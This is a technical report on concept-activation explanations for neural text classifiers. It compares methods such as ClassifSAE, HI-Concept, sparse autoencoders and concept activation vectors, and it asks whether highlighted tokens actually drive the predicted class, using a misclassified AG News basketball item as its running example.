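# Concept activations as explanations for text classifiers, and how to test whether highlighted tokens drive the predicted class

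## What concept activations are said to explain

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks built on language models. They process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), convert it into long lists of numbers and compute a score for each class, but they don't produce a reason that a person could read. Concept-based explanation is meant to supply one. Researchers look for patterns in the network's internal numbers that correspond to a concept people can name, like basketball or computer security. They then measure how strongly each pattern is present for a given text and highlight the tokens that made it strong. The reader sees a few highlighted words, a named concept and a predicted class, and naturally takes the words to be the reason for the class.

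In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) use concept activations to explain a classifier's mistake. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to sort short news items from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The classifier wrongly put a report that Lithuania beat the United States 94–90 in Olympic men's basketball under World instead of Sports. The team examined the concepts extracted by their method, ClassifSAE, which trains a small network to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few active units. Three concepts were active on this item, two associated with Sports and one with World. When the team traced the World concept's activation back to the words, "(AFP) AFP", the tag of the news agency Agence France-Presse, stood out. They think the tag strongly triggered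 the World concept, probably because it appears so often in world news, and that the concept's high activation led the model to predict World.

That may well be right, since classifiers do learn shortcuts of this kind. But the tag is the cause only if several different things are true, and the highlighted words are evidence about only one of them.

### The classifier in two blocks

Le Bail and colleagues split the classifier in two at some layer. The lower block turns the text $x$ into a hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that represents a token, or a whole text, at that layer. The upper block turns $h$ into a raw score for each class, called a logit, and normalisation converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

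Concepts are computed from the hidden state $h$ at the cut. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept broadly enough to cover most methods, as a function $a(h)$ that takes a hidden state and returns a single real number, where a positive number means that the concept is active. The function is called a virtual neuron, and the number it returns is the concept activation. The function can pick out one existing neuron, or it can be a weighted sum, $v^\top h + b$, in which $v$ is a direction in the space of hidden states and the activation measures how far $h$ extends along it. The basic sparse autoencoder (SAE), the type of network that ClassifSAE builds on, computes this weighted sum and then sets negative values to zero.

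This definition does not involve the upper block, so one could delete that block and still compute every concept activation exactly as before. The concept's name is not part of the function either. A person or a language model adds it after looking at the texts and tokens on which the activation is high. Le Bail and colleagues assign a concept to the class on whose articles its average activation is highest, so the label "World concept" describes which articles activate the concept and does not establish how the concept affects the World score.

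### Three claims in one picture

The explanation of the basketball item runs together three claims:

- Token to concept: the AFP tag raises the activation of the World concept.
- Concept to class: the World concept raises the World score.
- Token to class: the AFP tag raises the World score.

The highlighting is evidence about the token-to-concept claim. Le Bail and colleagues computed it with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a chosen output, in this case the concept activation, not the World score. They add that gradient-based methods are noisy and often give diffuse results. They do not report testing this sentence directly by removing the concept from the hidden state or the tag from the text. They also note that few methods yet link concepts to both the input sentence and the model's output.

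Many methods skip the concept and score each token directly against the class. Such a score is called an attribution. Li and colleagues object that attributions identify "where" the model looks rather than "what" it comprehends. A high score on "AFP", for example, would not show whether the classifier had picked up on foreign news, agency copy in general, or a quirk of punctuation. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same complaint about detectors of AI-written text, where token scores leave it unclear why particular tokens are predictive. Concepts should fill that gap by naming what the model found at the tokens the attribution highlights, but they add a step to the explanation, which must then link the tokens to the concept and the concept to the class.

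Unusually, Dugan and colleagues link concepts to the predicted class by training a new, simple classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of concept activations. Each concept's contribution to the logit is its weight times its activation, so it can be calculated directly. But this calculation applies only to the new classifier, not to the neural detector that the concepts came from. Anyone who wants to explain the original detector has to establish the link by experiment.

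*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, sorts such experiments into two groups. In the first, researchers change the input, for example by removing a word from a short phrase, and measure the effect on a neuron. In the second, they change the neuron, for example by suppressing or doubling its activation, and measure the effect on the output. The first group corresponds to the token-to-concept claim and the second to the concept-to-class claim, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

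There is decent evidence that what activates a concept can differ from what the concept promotes in the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 SAE concepts from every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. They used each concept's direction to derive a list of associated words. They then gave the concept an input score for how well the tokens that activate it match the list, and an output score for how much amplifying it makes the model produce words from the list. Concepts rarely scored high on both. One that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined 215 concepts with well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the concepts. Usually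 they were still related in an intelligible way. For example, a concept that activates on tourism promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Occasionally there was no visible connection, as with a concept that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

Both studies used models that generate text, whose output is a next token drawn from a huge vocabulary. A concept has far fewer ways to affect a classifier with four classes, so the percentages may not carry over. A concept's effect still needs to be measured separately, because co-occurrence is a poor substitute. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that displays concepts for another AG News classifier. One of its concepts activates on sports statistics, and the articles that activate it have a high average probability of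 Sports at every level of activation. This pattern would appear whether the concept drove the Sports score or did nothing, since an article full of match statistics is nearly always a sports article and contains plenty of other evidence for the classifier to use.

### Why two true links may not make a chain

Even if one experiment on the basketball item shows that the tag raises the World concept, and the other shows that the World concept raises the World score, it does not follow that the tag raises the World score.

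*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the fallacy with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. Yet nobody would say that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived if it had never rolled. The boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the duck, and these two effects cancel.

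The same thing can happen in a hidden state. Take the text with the tag and the text without it, and compare the two hidden states. An SAE describes the difference as a sum of changes in concept activations, $\Delta a_j$, each multiplied by the direction $d_j$ that concept $j$ adds to the hidden state, plus a remainder $e$ that the SAE fails to rebuild. If $g$ stands for the sensitivity of the World logit to each number in the hidden state, then to a first approximation the tag changes the World logit by

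$$\Delta s \approx \sum_j (g \cdot d_j)\,\Delta a_j + g \cdot e.$$

The World concept supplies one term of this sum. The token-to-concept claim is that its $\Delta a_j$ is positive, and the concept-to-class claim is roughly that its $g \cdot d_j$ is positive. If both hold, their product is positive too, but neither claim constrains the other terms. In a made-up example, the tag adds 3 units to the World concept at 0.5 logits per unit, which raises the World logit by 1.5, while its effects on other concepts and on the remainder lower it by 1.4. The net increase is only 0.1.

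Suppose instead that the other terms are zero and the full 1.5 reaches the World logit. The predicted class may still not depend on the tag. If World leads Sports by 4 logits, the classifier predicts World with or without the tag. And if the concept raises the Sports logit as much as the World logit, the gap between them does not change. So it matters whether an explanation is about a logit, a probability or the predicted class. If the other terms are not zero, the tag could drive the World score mostly through them, and the display would then highlight the right token but name the wrong concept.

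Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that are together sufficient for the chain to hold from its first item to its last. Changes in the first item must be able to produce every value that the middle item can take, and the middle item must lie on every path from the first to the last. Mueller thinks that single neurons or SAE concepts will seldom meet these conditions, because a network has so many parallel paths. A complete hidden state is more likely to meet them, provided that it is everything the upper block receives. That proviso needs care with Pythia-1B, where Le Bail and colleagues extract concepts after the second-to-last layer, from the hidden state of the token just before the answer. The last layer can also draw on the hidden states of all the earlier tokens.

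### What it means for a token to drive the class

In this report, a token drives the predicted class if removing or replacing it, while keeping the rest of the text the same, changes the class. In the graded version, a token drives a class score to the extent that this intervention changes the score. A token that merely tends to appear in texts of that class does not meet the definition.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, distinguish two ways a token can be important. A token is necessary if changing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same as long as the token does. Their example is a hate speech classifier given the sentence "I hate women". In a good classifier, "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, because many harmless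 sentences mention women. If the word is sufficient, the classifier will also flag sentences like "I live with two women".

They define both as probabilities over texts $c$ in the neighbourhood of the original. Let the token at position $i$ be $a$, let $a'$ be some alternative to it, let $y$ be the predicted class and $y'$ another class, and write $c_{i \leftarrow a'}$ for the text $c$ after someone has put $a'$ at position $i$. Then

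$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big),$$
$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big).$$

For the basketball item, the AFP tag's necessity is how often the prediction changes from World to another class when we replace the tag in this and similar items. Its sufficiency is how often the prediction changes to World when we insert the tag into similar items that the classifier does not call World. The two rates can differ. The item also names two countries and the Olympics, which may push the prediction towards World too. If so, the tag might be enough to change the prediction to World for many sports reports and still be unnecessary in this one.

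The definition by intervention can miss causes when two of them are each enough to produce an effect, a problem Mueller discusses as overdetermination. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes them one at a time will miss both. The basketball item could be a small example, because the tag occurs in it twice, once in brackets and once without.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single prediction ("The tag made the classifier label this report World"), while a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole ("This classifier treats AFP tags as a sign of world news"). Either could be true without the other, because a general tendency may be too weak to decide a given item, and a token that decides one item may have no consistent effect elsewhere. Averaging raises a similar problem for concepts, so Le Bail and colleagues distinguish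 the effect of removing a concept averaged over all texts from the effect averaged over only those texts where the concept is active. A concept that is active on few texts can look unimportant by the first measure and matter a great deal by the second.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds sensible but has little to do with the model's computation. Such an explanation is worse for the judge than one that looks wrong.

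By this standard the AFP story is highly plausible, because it accounts for a puzzling error and points to a shortcut that anyone can understand, but neither is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and have no use for the explanation. They also rule out human-provided labels, since these reflect what the model ought to do. Better user performance does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Although every highlight would be false as an explanation, users would learn to spot the model's errors.

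*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares highlights of single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one standard measure of faithfulness. Sun also adds utility as a quality, meaning whether an explanation helps people do something, such as catch a wrong answer.

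Jacovi and Goldberg treat highlighted text as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered, and these claims can be tested. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must go wrong on some inputs. They therefore don't expect any method to pass every test, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and texts. For the basketball item, that means measuring how far the probability of World falls when both copies of the tag are removed, and checking whether the same happens with other sports reports from the agency.

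## Obtaining concepts from a classifier's hidden states

The concepts an explanation can mention depend on how they were extracted. Le Bail and colleagues also ran an older method, HI-Concept, on the misclassified basketball report, using the same classifier and hidden state. HI-Concept's four most active concepts gave no useful hint about the error.

The procedures differ mainly in what they require of the user. A user who already has a concept in mind can define it with examples, while an algorithm can search the hidden states for recurring patterns if the user has none. A user who is free to replace the classifier can train one that computes the class from concept scores. Most of the basic ideas date from 2017 to 2023. Sparse autoencoders have since become a common choice for the search, partly because, as Kerrigan and colleagues note, they need neither labelled data nor a predefined list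 of concepts.

### Defining a concept with examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector for image classifiers. For text, the recipe is:

1. Collect texts that contain the concept and a comparison set, usually of random texts.
2. Run both sets through the lower block and store the hidden states at the chosen layer.
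3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of hidden states. Its boundary has the form $w^\top h + b = 0$.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, on the side of the concept's examples, and scale it to length one: $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$.

The concept activation of a new text is then $v^\top h$. A cheaper variant skips the training and subtracts one average from another,

$$v = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} h(x),$$

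where $X^+$ and $X^-$ are the texts with and without the concept. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this version because earlier work found it the best compromise between accuracy and cost.

The approach is useful for testing a specific suspicion about a classifier. It works for any concept the user can illustrate, leaves the classifier unchanged, and needs few examples (Kim and colleagues used 30 images in some experiments). Choosing the comparison set is the hard part. Suppose a user suspects that the classifier relies on the AFP tag, and collects news items with and without it. If most of the tagged items are world news, the separator may learn to recognise world news instead of the tag. It would be better to compare sports reports with the tag to sports reports without it. Kim and colleagues use a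 similar contrast in their "relative" vectors, for instance separating striped textures from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random pictures.

A tutorial from Captum, a software library of explanation methods, shows how easily the examples can be badly chosen. It looks for a "positive adjectives" concept in a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Every example is seven tokens long. The concept examples surround a word or two, such as "so good" or "fantastic", with full stops, while the neutral ones are fragments of poems, so a separator could do well just by detecting the full stops. The tutorial repeats the procedure with five neutral sets, but this would not reveal the problem because all five come from the same collection of poems. The list of positive adjectives also includes "grotesque". These examples are only for demonstration, but someone could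 make the same mistakes in a real project.

Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of examples produces a vector. They therefore train each concept's vector many times, typically 500, against new random examples each time, and keep the concept only if its estimated influence on the class is consistent. This filters out meaningless vectors, but a consistent vector can still have the wrong name. Sorting new inputs by their activation along the vector and inspecting the highest and lowest is a simple way to check the name. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector was responding to business clothing.

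User-defined concepts may also be incomplete, however carefully the examples are chosen. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts may each matter to a class and still leave most of the prediction unexplained. People also tend to test the concepts they already think matter.

### Factorising the hidden states of one class

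*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to find the concepts. It takes the texts that the classifier assigns to one class, correctly or not, and cuts them into excerpts. (For World, these texts would include the basketball report.) An excerpt should be long enough to express an idea and short enough to express only one, so *COCKATIEL* considers whole texts, sentences of at least six words, and clauses, and rejects one- or two-word pieces as too unfocused.

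The hidden states of the $n$ excerpts, each a list of $p$ numbers, form the rows of a matrix $A$. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates $A$ by the product of two much smaller matrices,

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad (U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared errors. $W$ has one column for each of $r$ concepts, which gives the concept's direction in the space of hidden states. $U$ has one row for each excerpt, which gives the activation of each concept in it. Because neither matrix contains negative numbers, concepts can only add to a hidden state and never cancel one another, which encourages solutions in which many activations are at or near zero. Jourdan and colleagues count a concept as present in an excerpt if its activation is in the top 10% for that concept. To analyse a new text, they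 keep $W$ fixed and solve for the activations alone, which also lets them trace a concept back to words by masking words and solving again.

The method has few settings and produces a separate list of concepts for each class. Its main restriction is that the hidden states must be non-negative. This holds after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but transformer hidden states generally contain negative values. A later variant, semi-non-negative factorisation, allows negative values in the hidden states and concept directions and requires only the activations to be non-negative.

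Another limitation is that the objective rewards accurate reconstruction of $A$ but does not depend on the upper block, so a pattern that is prominent in the hidden states gets a concept even if the classifier does not use it. Jourdan and colleagues therefore estimate each concept's importance in a later step. Other researchers include the classifier's output in the search for concepts.

### Using the classifier's output to find concepts

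Yeh and colleagues want a set of concepts that is sufficient to reproduce the classifier's decisions. Their method usually goes by the name of ConceptSHAP, which is strictly the importance score they propose with it. Each concept is a vector $v_j$ of length one, and they scale the hidden states to length one as well. The concept activation is the similarity of the two, cut off below a threshold $\beta$:

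$$a_j(h) = \begin{cases} v_j^\top h & \text{if } v_j^\top h \ge \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is there because a low similarity means only that the concept is absent, and differences between low values carry no information. A small two-layer network $R$ then takes the $m$ activations and produces a substitute hidden state $\hat h = R(a_1, \dots, a_m)$, which goes into the upper block $\psi$ in place of the original. Training adjusts the concept vectors and $R$ together so that $\psi(\hat h)$ gives the right class a high probability. The objective also includes a term that makes concepts easier to interpret,

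$$\lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{j}\sum_{h \in T_j} v_j^\top h \;-\; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} v_j^\top v_k ,$$

where $T_j$ contains the $K$ hidden states closest to concept $j$. Its first part pulls each concept towards real examples, and its second part pushes the concepts away from each other.

Yeh and colleagues measure the result with a completeness score. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the substitute hidden states minus the accuracy of guessing, divided by the same difference for the original classifier. For example, if a four-class classifier is right on 94% of texts and its concept-based version on 90%, completeness is $(90-25)/(94-25) \approx 0.94$. Completeness describes a set of concepts as a whole. In their example, a classifier's output depends on whether an odd or even number of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts is present. Knowing only $m-1$ of the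 concepts leaves the output a guess, so the completeness of those $m-1$ concepts is zero.

This score compares predictions with the true labels, so a concept set that corrects some of the classifier's errors and introduces others can look complete. Recovery accuracy, which Le Bail and colleagues use, counts how often the predicted class stays the same, so it is better for explaining an error like the basketball one. Both measures can be high even when $\hat h$ differs greatly from $h$, because nothing in ConceptSHAP's objective requires the two to be similar. $R$ may learn to produce hidden states that lead to the right class but have little else in common with the real ones.

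Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, object that such concepts may predict the output without influencing it. Their method, HI-Concept, keeps ConceptSHAP's architecture and minimises four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_e \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 / d + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}} .$$

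The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the class probabilities from $\hat h$ and those from $h$, so the target is now the classifier's own output. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the interpretability term above with its sign reversed. The third loss makes $\hat h$ resemble $h$, whose length is $d$. The new element is the causality loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{j \in S}\sum_{x} \left| \psi\big(R(a)\big) - \psi\big(R(a \text{ with } a_j = 0)\big) \right| ,$$

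which rewards concepts whose removal changes the class probabilities. $S$ is a random selection of concepts to remove. Zhao and colleagues recommend $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_e = 1$, which leaves only $\lambda_c$ to tune.

This is the method to choose if the priority is concepts with a large effect, and it does find them. But because it trains on that effect, a large effect is weaker evidence than it would be for a method that doesn't. Removing a concept is also less direct than in a factorisation, where each concept contributes a fixed direction to the hidden state and removing the concept subtracts that contribution. Concepts in HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP have no fixed direction, because $R$ is nonlinear and a concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are active.

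### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE usually has far more concepts than a factorisation does, but only a few can be active at once. In the TopK version,

$$a = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder computes one number for each unit. TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining units, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its activation. The training loss is

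$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state in the batch. The fraction is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than returning the average every time. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ counteracts dead units, which no longer activate on any text. Earlier SAEs limit the number of active units indirectly, by adding a penalty on the sum of the activations. With TopK, the user sets the number.

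An SAE has from twice to over a hundred times as many units as the hidden state has dimensions, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). When there are more than 100,000 units, nobody can name them all by hand. Most SAEs for language models are trained on huge, varied text collections, so most of their concepts are irrelevant to a given classification task.

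ClassifSAE adapts the SAE to a single classifier. Le Bail and colleagues train it from scratch on the classification dataset, using one hidden state per text, and say that 10,000 to 100,000 texts are enough. They set the number of units to twice the length of the hidden state and $K$ to 10. ClassifSAE differs from an ordinary TopK SAE in having two additions to the loss.

Le Bail and colleagues train a linear classifier together with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The classifier receives only a small subset of the SAE's units and has to reproduce the language model's predicted class from them, even when that prediction is wrong. This pushes information about the class into the subset, while the remaining units help to reconstruct the rest of the hidden state. After training, they keep the subset as the final concepts and set all other units to zero.

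The other addition is a penalty on units that activate on too many texts. The user chooses a maximum rate $\gamma$, which is 0.1 in their experiments. In a batch of $B$ texts, each unit may activate freely on the $T = \lfloor \gamma B \rfloor$ texts where it is strongest. Any further activation adds to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin \text{top}_T(j)} |a_j(h_i)| .$$

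With batches of 500 texts, a unit can be active on 50 of them without penalty. The penalty may be needed because the datasets are small. Training runs through ten million hidden states in total, so it passes over the 120,000 AG News training texts about 83 times. Le Bail and colleagues think this repetition leads some units to activate on a large share of the texts, because that improves the reconstruction.

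The total loss gives the classifier a weight of 1 and the other two parts a weight of 0.01 each. The example concepts are narrower than classes such as "Sports" and "World", and include concepts for technology corporations and for cybersecurity and spam. In tests with and without each addition, the joint classifier mainly increased the concepts' effect on the output, while the penalty mainly made the texts that activate a concept more alike. An ordinary SAE did worst on both measures.

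The evidence that ClassifSAE finds better concepts varies by dataset, though. Le Bail and colleagues score a concept by the average similarity between all pairs of texts that activate it, using vectors from a separate sentence-encoding model. On AG News, ClassifSAE scores 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the language model, and the four other methods score 0.06 to 0.14. On IMDB film reviews, all five methods score between 0.29 and 0.32, perhaps because film reviews resemble each other whatever concepts they contain.

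ClassifSAE is also faster to train than HI-Concept. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training took 14 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 84 for HI-Concept, because ClassifSAE uses stored hidden states and predicted labels without running the upper block. However, it trains with a linear classifier in place of the upper block, so a unit may help the linear classifier without affecting the upper block's output. Evaluations of the concepts should therefore run the upper block, as Le Bail and colleagues do.

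### Classifiers that compute the class from concept scores

A concept bottleneck classifier removes the need for a stand-in by making the concepts part of the model. It computes a score $c_j(h)$ for each concept and, like the classifier that Dugan and colleagues trained, uses a weighted sum of the scores as the logit of class $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j(h) + b_k .$$

Bhan and colleagues build such a classifier, CT-CBM, on top of a fine-tuned language model and without human labels. Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, lists the topics of each text. A clustering algorithm then merges similar topics, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" are both grouped under "supernatural entities". Each cluster is a candidate concept, and its vector is the difference of averages described above. CT-CBM ranks the candidates for inclusion by their estimated importance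 to the original classifier, multiplied by how well their vectors detect them.

The detection score puts rare concepts at a disadvantage, however clearly the hidden states represent them. The rule counts a concept as present whenever its activation is above the median, so it flags half of all texts. A concept that occurs in 5% of texts can then have a precision of at most 10%, which limits its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) to about 18.

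Training starts with a set of concepts that covers at least 99% of the texts and adds more in rounds. In each round, the loss is

$$\lambda \, \text{CE}\big(c(h),\, c^*\big) + \text{CE}\big(s + r(h),\, y\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, $c^*$ records which concepts the annotations assign to the text, and $y$ is the true class. The term $r(h)$ is a residual connection, a direct link from the hidden state to the class that bypasses the concepts. Training ends when a version without the residual connection reaches 95% of the performance of the version with it, and Bhan and colleagues then delete the connection. The final classifiers use 12 to 19 concepts. On AG News, with BERT as the underlying model, the result is right on 90.6% of texts, against 91.0% for the original. On medical abstracts, accuracy falls from 62.7% to 56.7%.

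The step from concept to class can now be inspected, but a score called "financial terms" may not measure financial terms. The first version of *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan et al., 2025) describes this problem, known as leakage, in which the final layer uses information in the concept scores other than the presence of the concept. For instance, if a score of 0.6 tends to go with Business and 0.7 with Sci/Tech, the final layer can use the difference to separate the classes, even though both scores nominally report the same financial terms. The model can then predict the correct class even if the scores don't detect their concepts.

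The residual connection is supposed to reduce leakage by giving such information another route during training, but the results leave room for doubt. When CT-CBM learns from the topic annotations, its accuracy on AG News is 91.1%, but its F1 score for detecting the concepts is only 52.1. With more expensive annotations, which check each text for each concept separately, the F1 score rises to 74.5 and accuracy hardly changes. High accuracy evidently doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could noisy annotations, if a rough measure of a dozen topics is enough to sort news into four classes.

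Individual cases suggest that some concept names are wrong. Replacing "stock" with "man" in one news item changed the prediction from Business to Sports, and the explanation shifted from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". In another item, replacing "Pfizer" with "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" with "AI" activated a concept called "Security and identification methods". However, making four corrections to concept scores by hand raised accuracy on AG News from 90.6% to 91.8%, so the scores must carry at least some of their intended meaning.

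Dugan and colleagues build their detectors of AI-written text from SAE concepts instead of annotated topics. They run SAEs on every token at four layers of Gemma-2-2b and keep each unit's highest activation in the document. A language model describes each unit in up to 20 words, then uses only that description to predict how strongly the unit activates on other documents. The team discards units whose predicted and true activations correlate below a threshold, such as 0.7. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero computes the class from the remaining units' activations.

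Filtering the descriptions addresses the naming problem directly, but it can miss dependencies that never vary in the data. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out the dependence on "Hello". In an informal check, they turned some descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the activations. About half were essentially exact, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

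Their results also show why it matters which model the concepts come from. A classifier that used concepts from the fine-tuned detector nearly matched the detector on familiar kinds of text, with an F1 score of 96.8 against 98.0. Classifiers that used concepts from the original Gemma model did much better than the detector on some unfamiliar texts (94.2 against 86.8 in one comparison). These classifiers may be better detectors, but they don't explain the fine-tuned detector because their concepts don't come from it.

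### What current software offers

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes Interpreto, an open-source library that is a fair guide to what a practitioner can use without writing new code. The library splits a model at a chosen layer, collects hidden states, learns concepts from them, names the concepts and estimates their importance. Its 15 options for learning concepts include single neurons; ordinary, semi-non-negative and convex matrix factorisation; independent component analysis (ICA); and five kinds of SAE, including TopK. It does not yet offer concept activation vectors, which the team plans to add. It also does not list ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept or ClassifSAE, though Le Bail and colleagues have released code for ClassifSAE.

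For most text classifiers, a factorisation or an SAE is the practical starting point. A factorisation runs in minutes, while Poché and colleagues warn that large SAEs can take hours. ClassifSAE is worth the extra set-up when the aim is a short list of concepts tied to the predicted class. Concept activation vectors are still the right tool for a question about one concept, and are simple enough to compute without a library.

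### Choosing the layer, the hidden state and the number of concepts

Yeh and colleagues advise starting at the layer closest to the output and moving to earlier layers until the concepts suit the purpose, since later layers contain more abstract concepts and earlier layers more specific ones. When Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of two classifiers, recovery accuracy mostly fell towards the earlier layers, which have not yet combined information from the whole text. Texts that activate the same concept were generally more similar in the later layers, though the pattern was irregular. A late layer is therefore a safe default, although a concept found so close to the output may represent little more than the class itself.

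The next choice is between one hidden state per text and one per token. Classifiers like BERT collect information about the whole text in a special token at the start, and generative models used as classifiers do so in the token just before the answer. Both Le Bail and colleagues and Poché and colleagues recommend this single hidden state for classification. It is what the classifier uses for its decision, or close to it, and it tends to give concepts at the level of topics. But the concept activation then belongs to the whole text, so finding the responsible tokens takes another step. Using hidden states for every token makes that step easier, but the concepts are often narrower. In the detectors of AI-written text, the most influential concepts respond to things like the word "thorough" or an opening square bracket. Keeping only the highest activation in a document also discards how often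 a concept occurs.

There is no formula for the number of concepts. Too few will blend different ideas together or fail to reproduce the predictions, and too many will give near-duplicates that nobody wants to read. CT-CBM adds concepts until more make little difference. Le Bail and colleagues used 20 for every method and dataset, which allows a direct comparison. These are their results for the classifier in the basketball example, Pythia-1B on AG News:

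| Method | Recovery accuracy | Share of texts on which a concept is active (average) | Similarity of texts that activate the same concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.6% | 100% | 0.06 |
| ConceptSHAP | 98.6% | 24.6% | 0.13 |
| HI-Concept | 99.7% | 47.5% | 0.09 |
| TopK SAE | 98.9% | 26.4% | 0.13 |
| ClassifSAE | 99.4% | 8.1% | 0.14 |

Recovery accuracy is nearly perfect for every method, including ICA, which splits the hidden states into statistically independent components whether or not they are meaningful. A low value would be a reason to reject a set of concepts, but a high value is easy to get at a late layer. For example, four concepts that simply matched the four classes would have a recovery accuracy of 100%.

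The activation rates are more informative. The presence of a unit that is active on nearly every text can't help explain why two texts got different classes. A rate close to one divided by the number of classes is also suspicious, because a concept that restates a class would have that rate. ConceptSHAP's average rate on AG News, which has four equally large classes, is between 21% and 26% for all seven language models in the study. On IMDB, which has two, it is between 43% and 49% for six of the seven. These averages can't prove that the concepts merely restate the classes, but they are a good reason to look at the texts that activate the concepts. ClassifSAE's low rate is partly due to its penalty, which could also split a common concept into several pieces.

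At the other extreme, dead units waste capacity, and units that activate on only a handful of texts can look very coherent because those texts happen to be similar. SAE units also often have tiny non-zero activations that are only noise, so Le Bail and colleagues divide each unit's activations into a low and a high group and count only the high group as active.

Retraining from a different random starting point tests whether the same concepts come back. Interpreto includes a measure of this stability, and its developers cite work that found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Le Bail and colleagues report results from a single starting point, so it is unknown whether another run would produce the same World concept.

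Poché and colleagues write that an uninterpretable concept can come from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation, and that there is no established way to find out which. In one example, they applied a factorisation with 20 concepts to 100 AG News texts and had a language model name the results. The first ten names included "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". The concepts themselves may overlap, or the naming instructions may have been too vague.

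## Turning a concept activation into highlighted tokens

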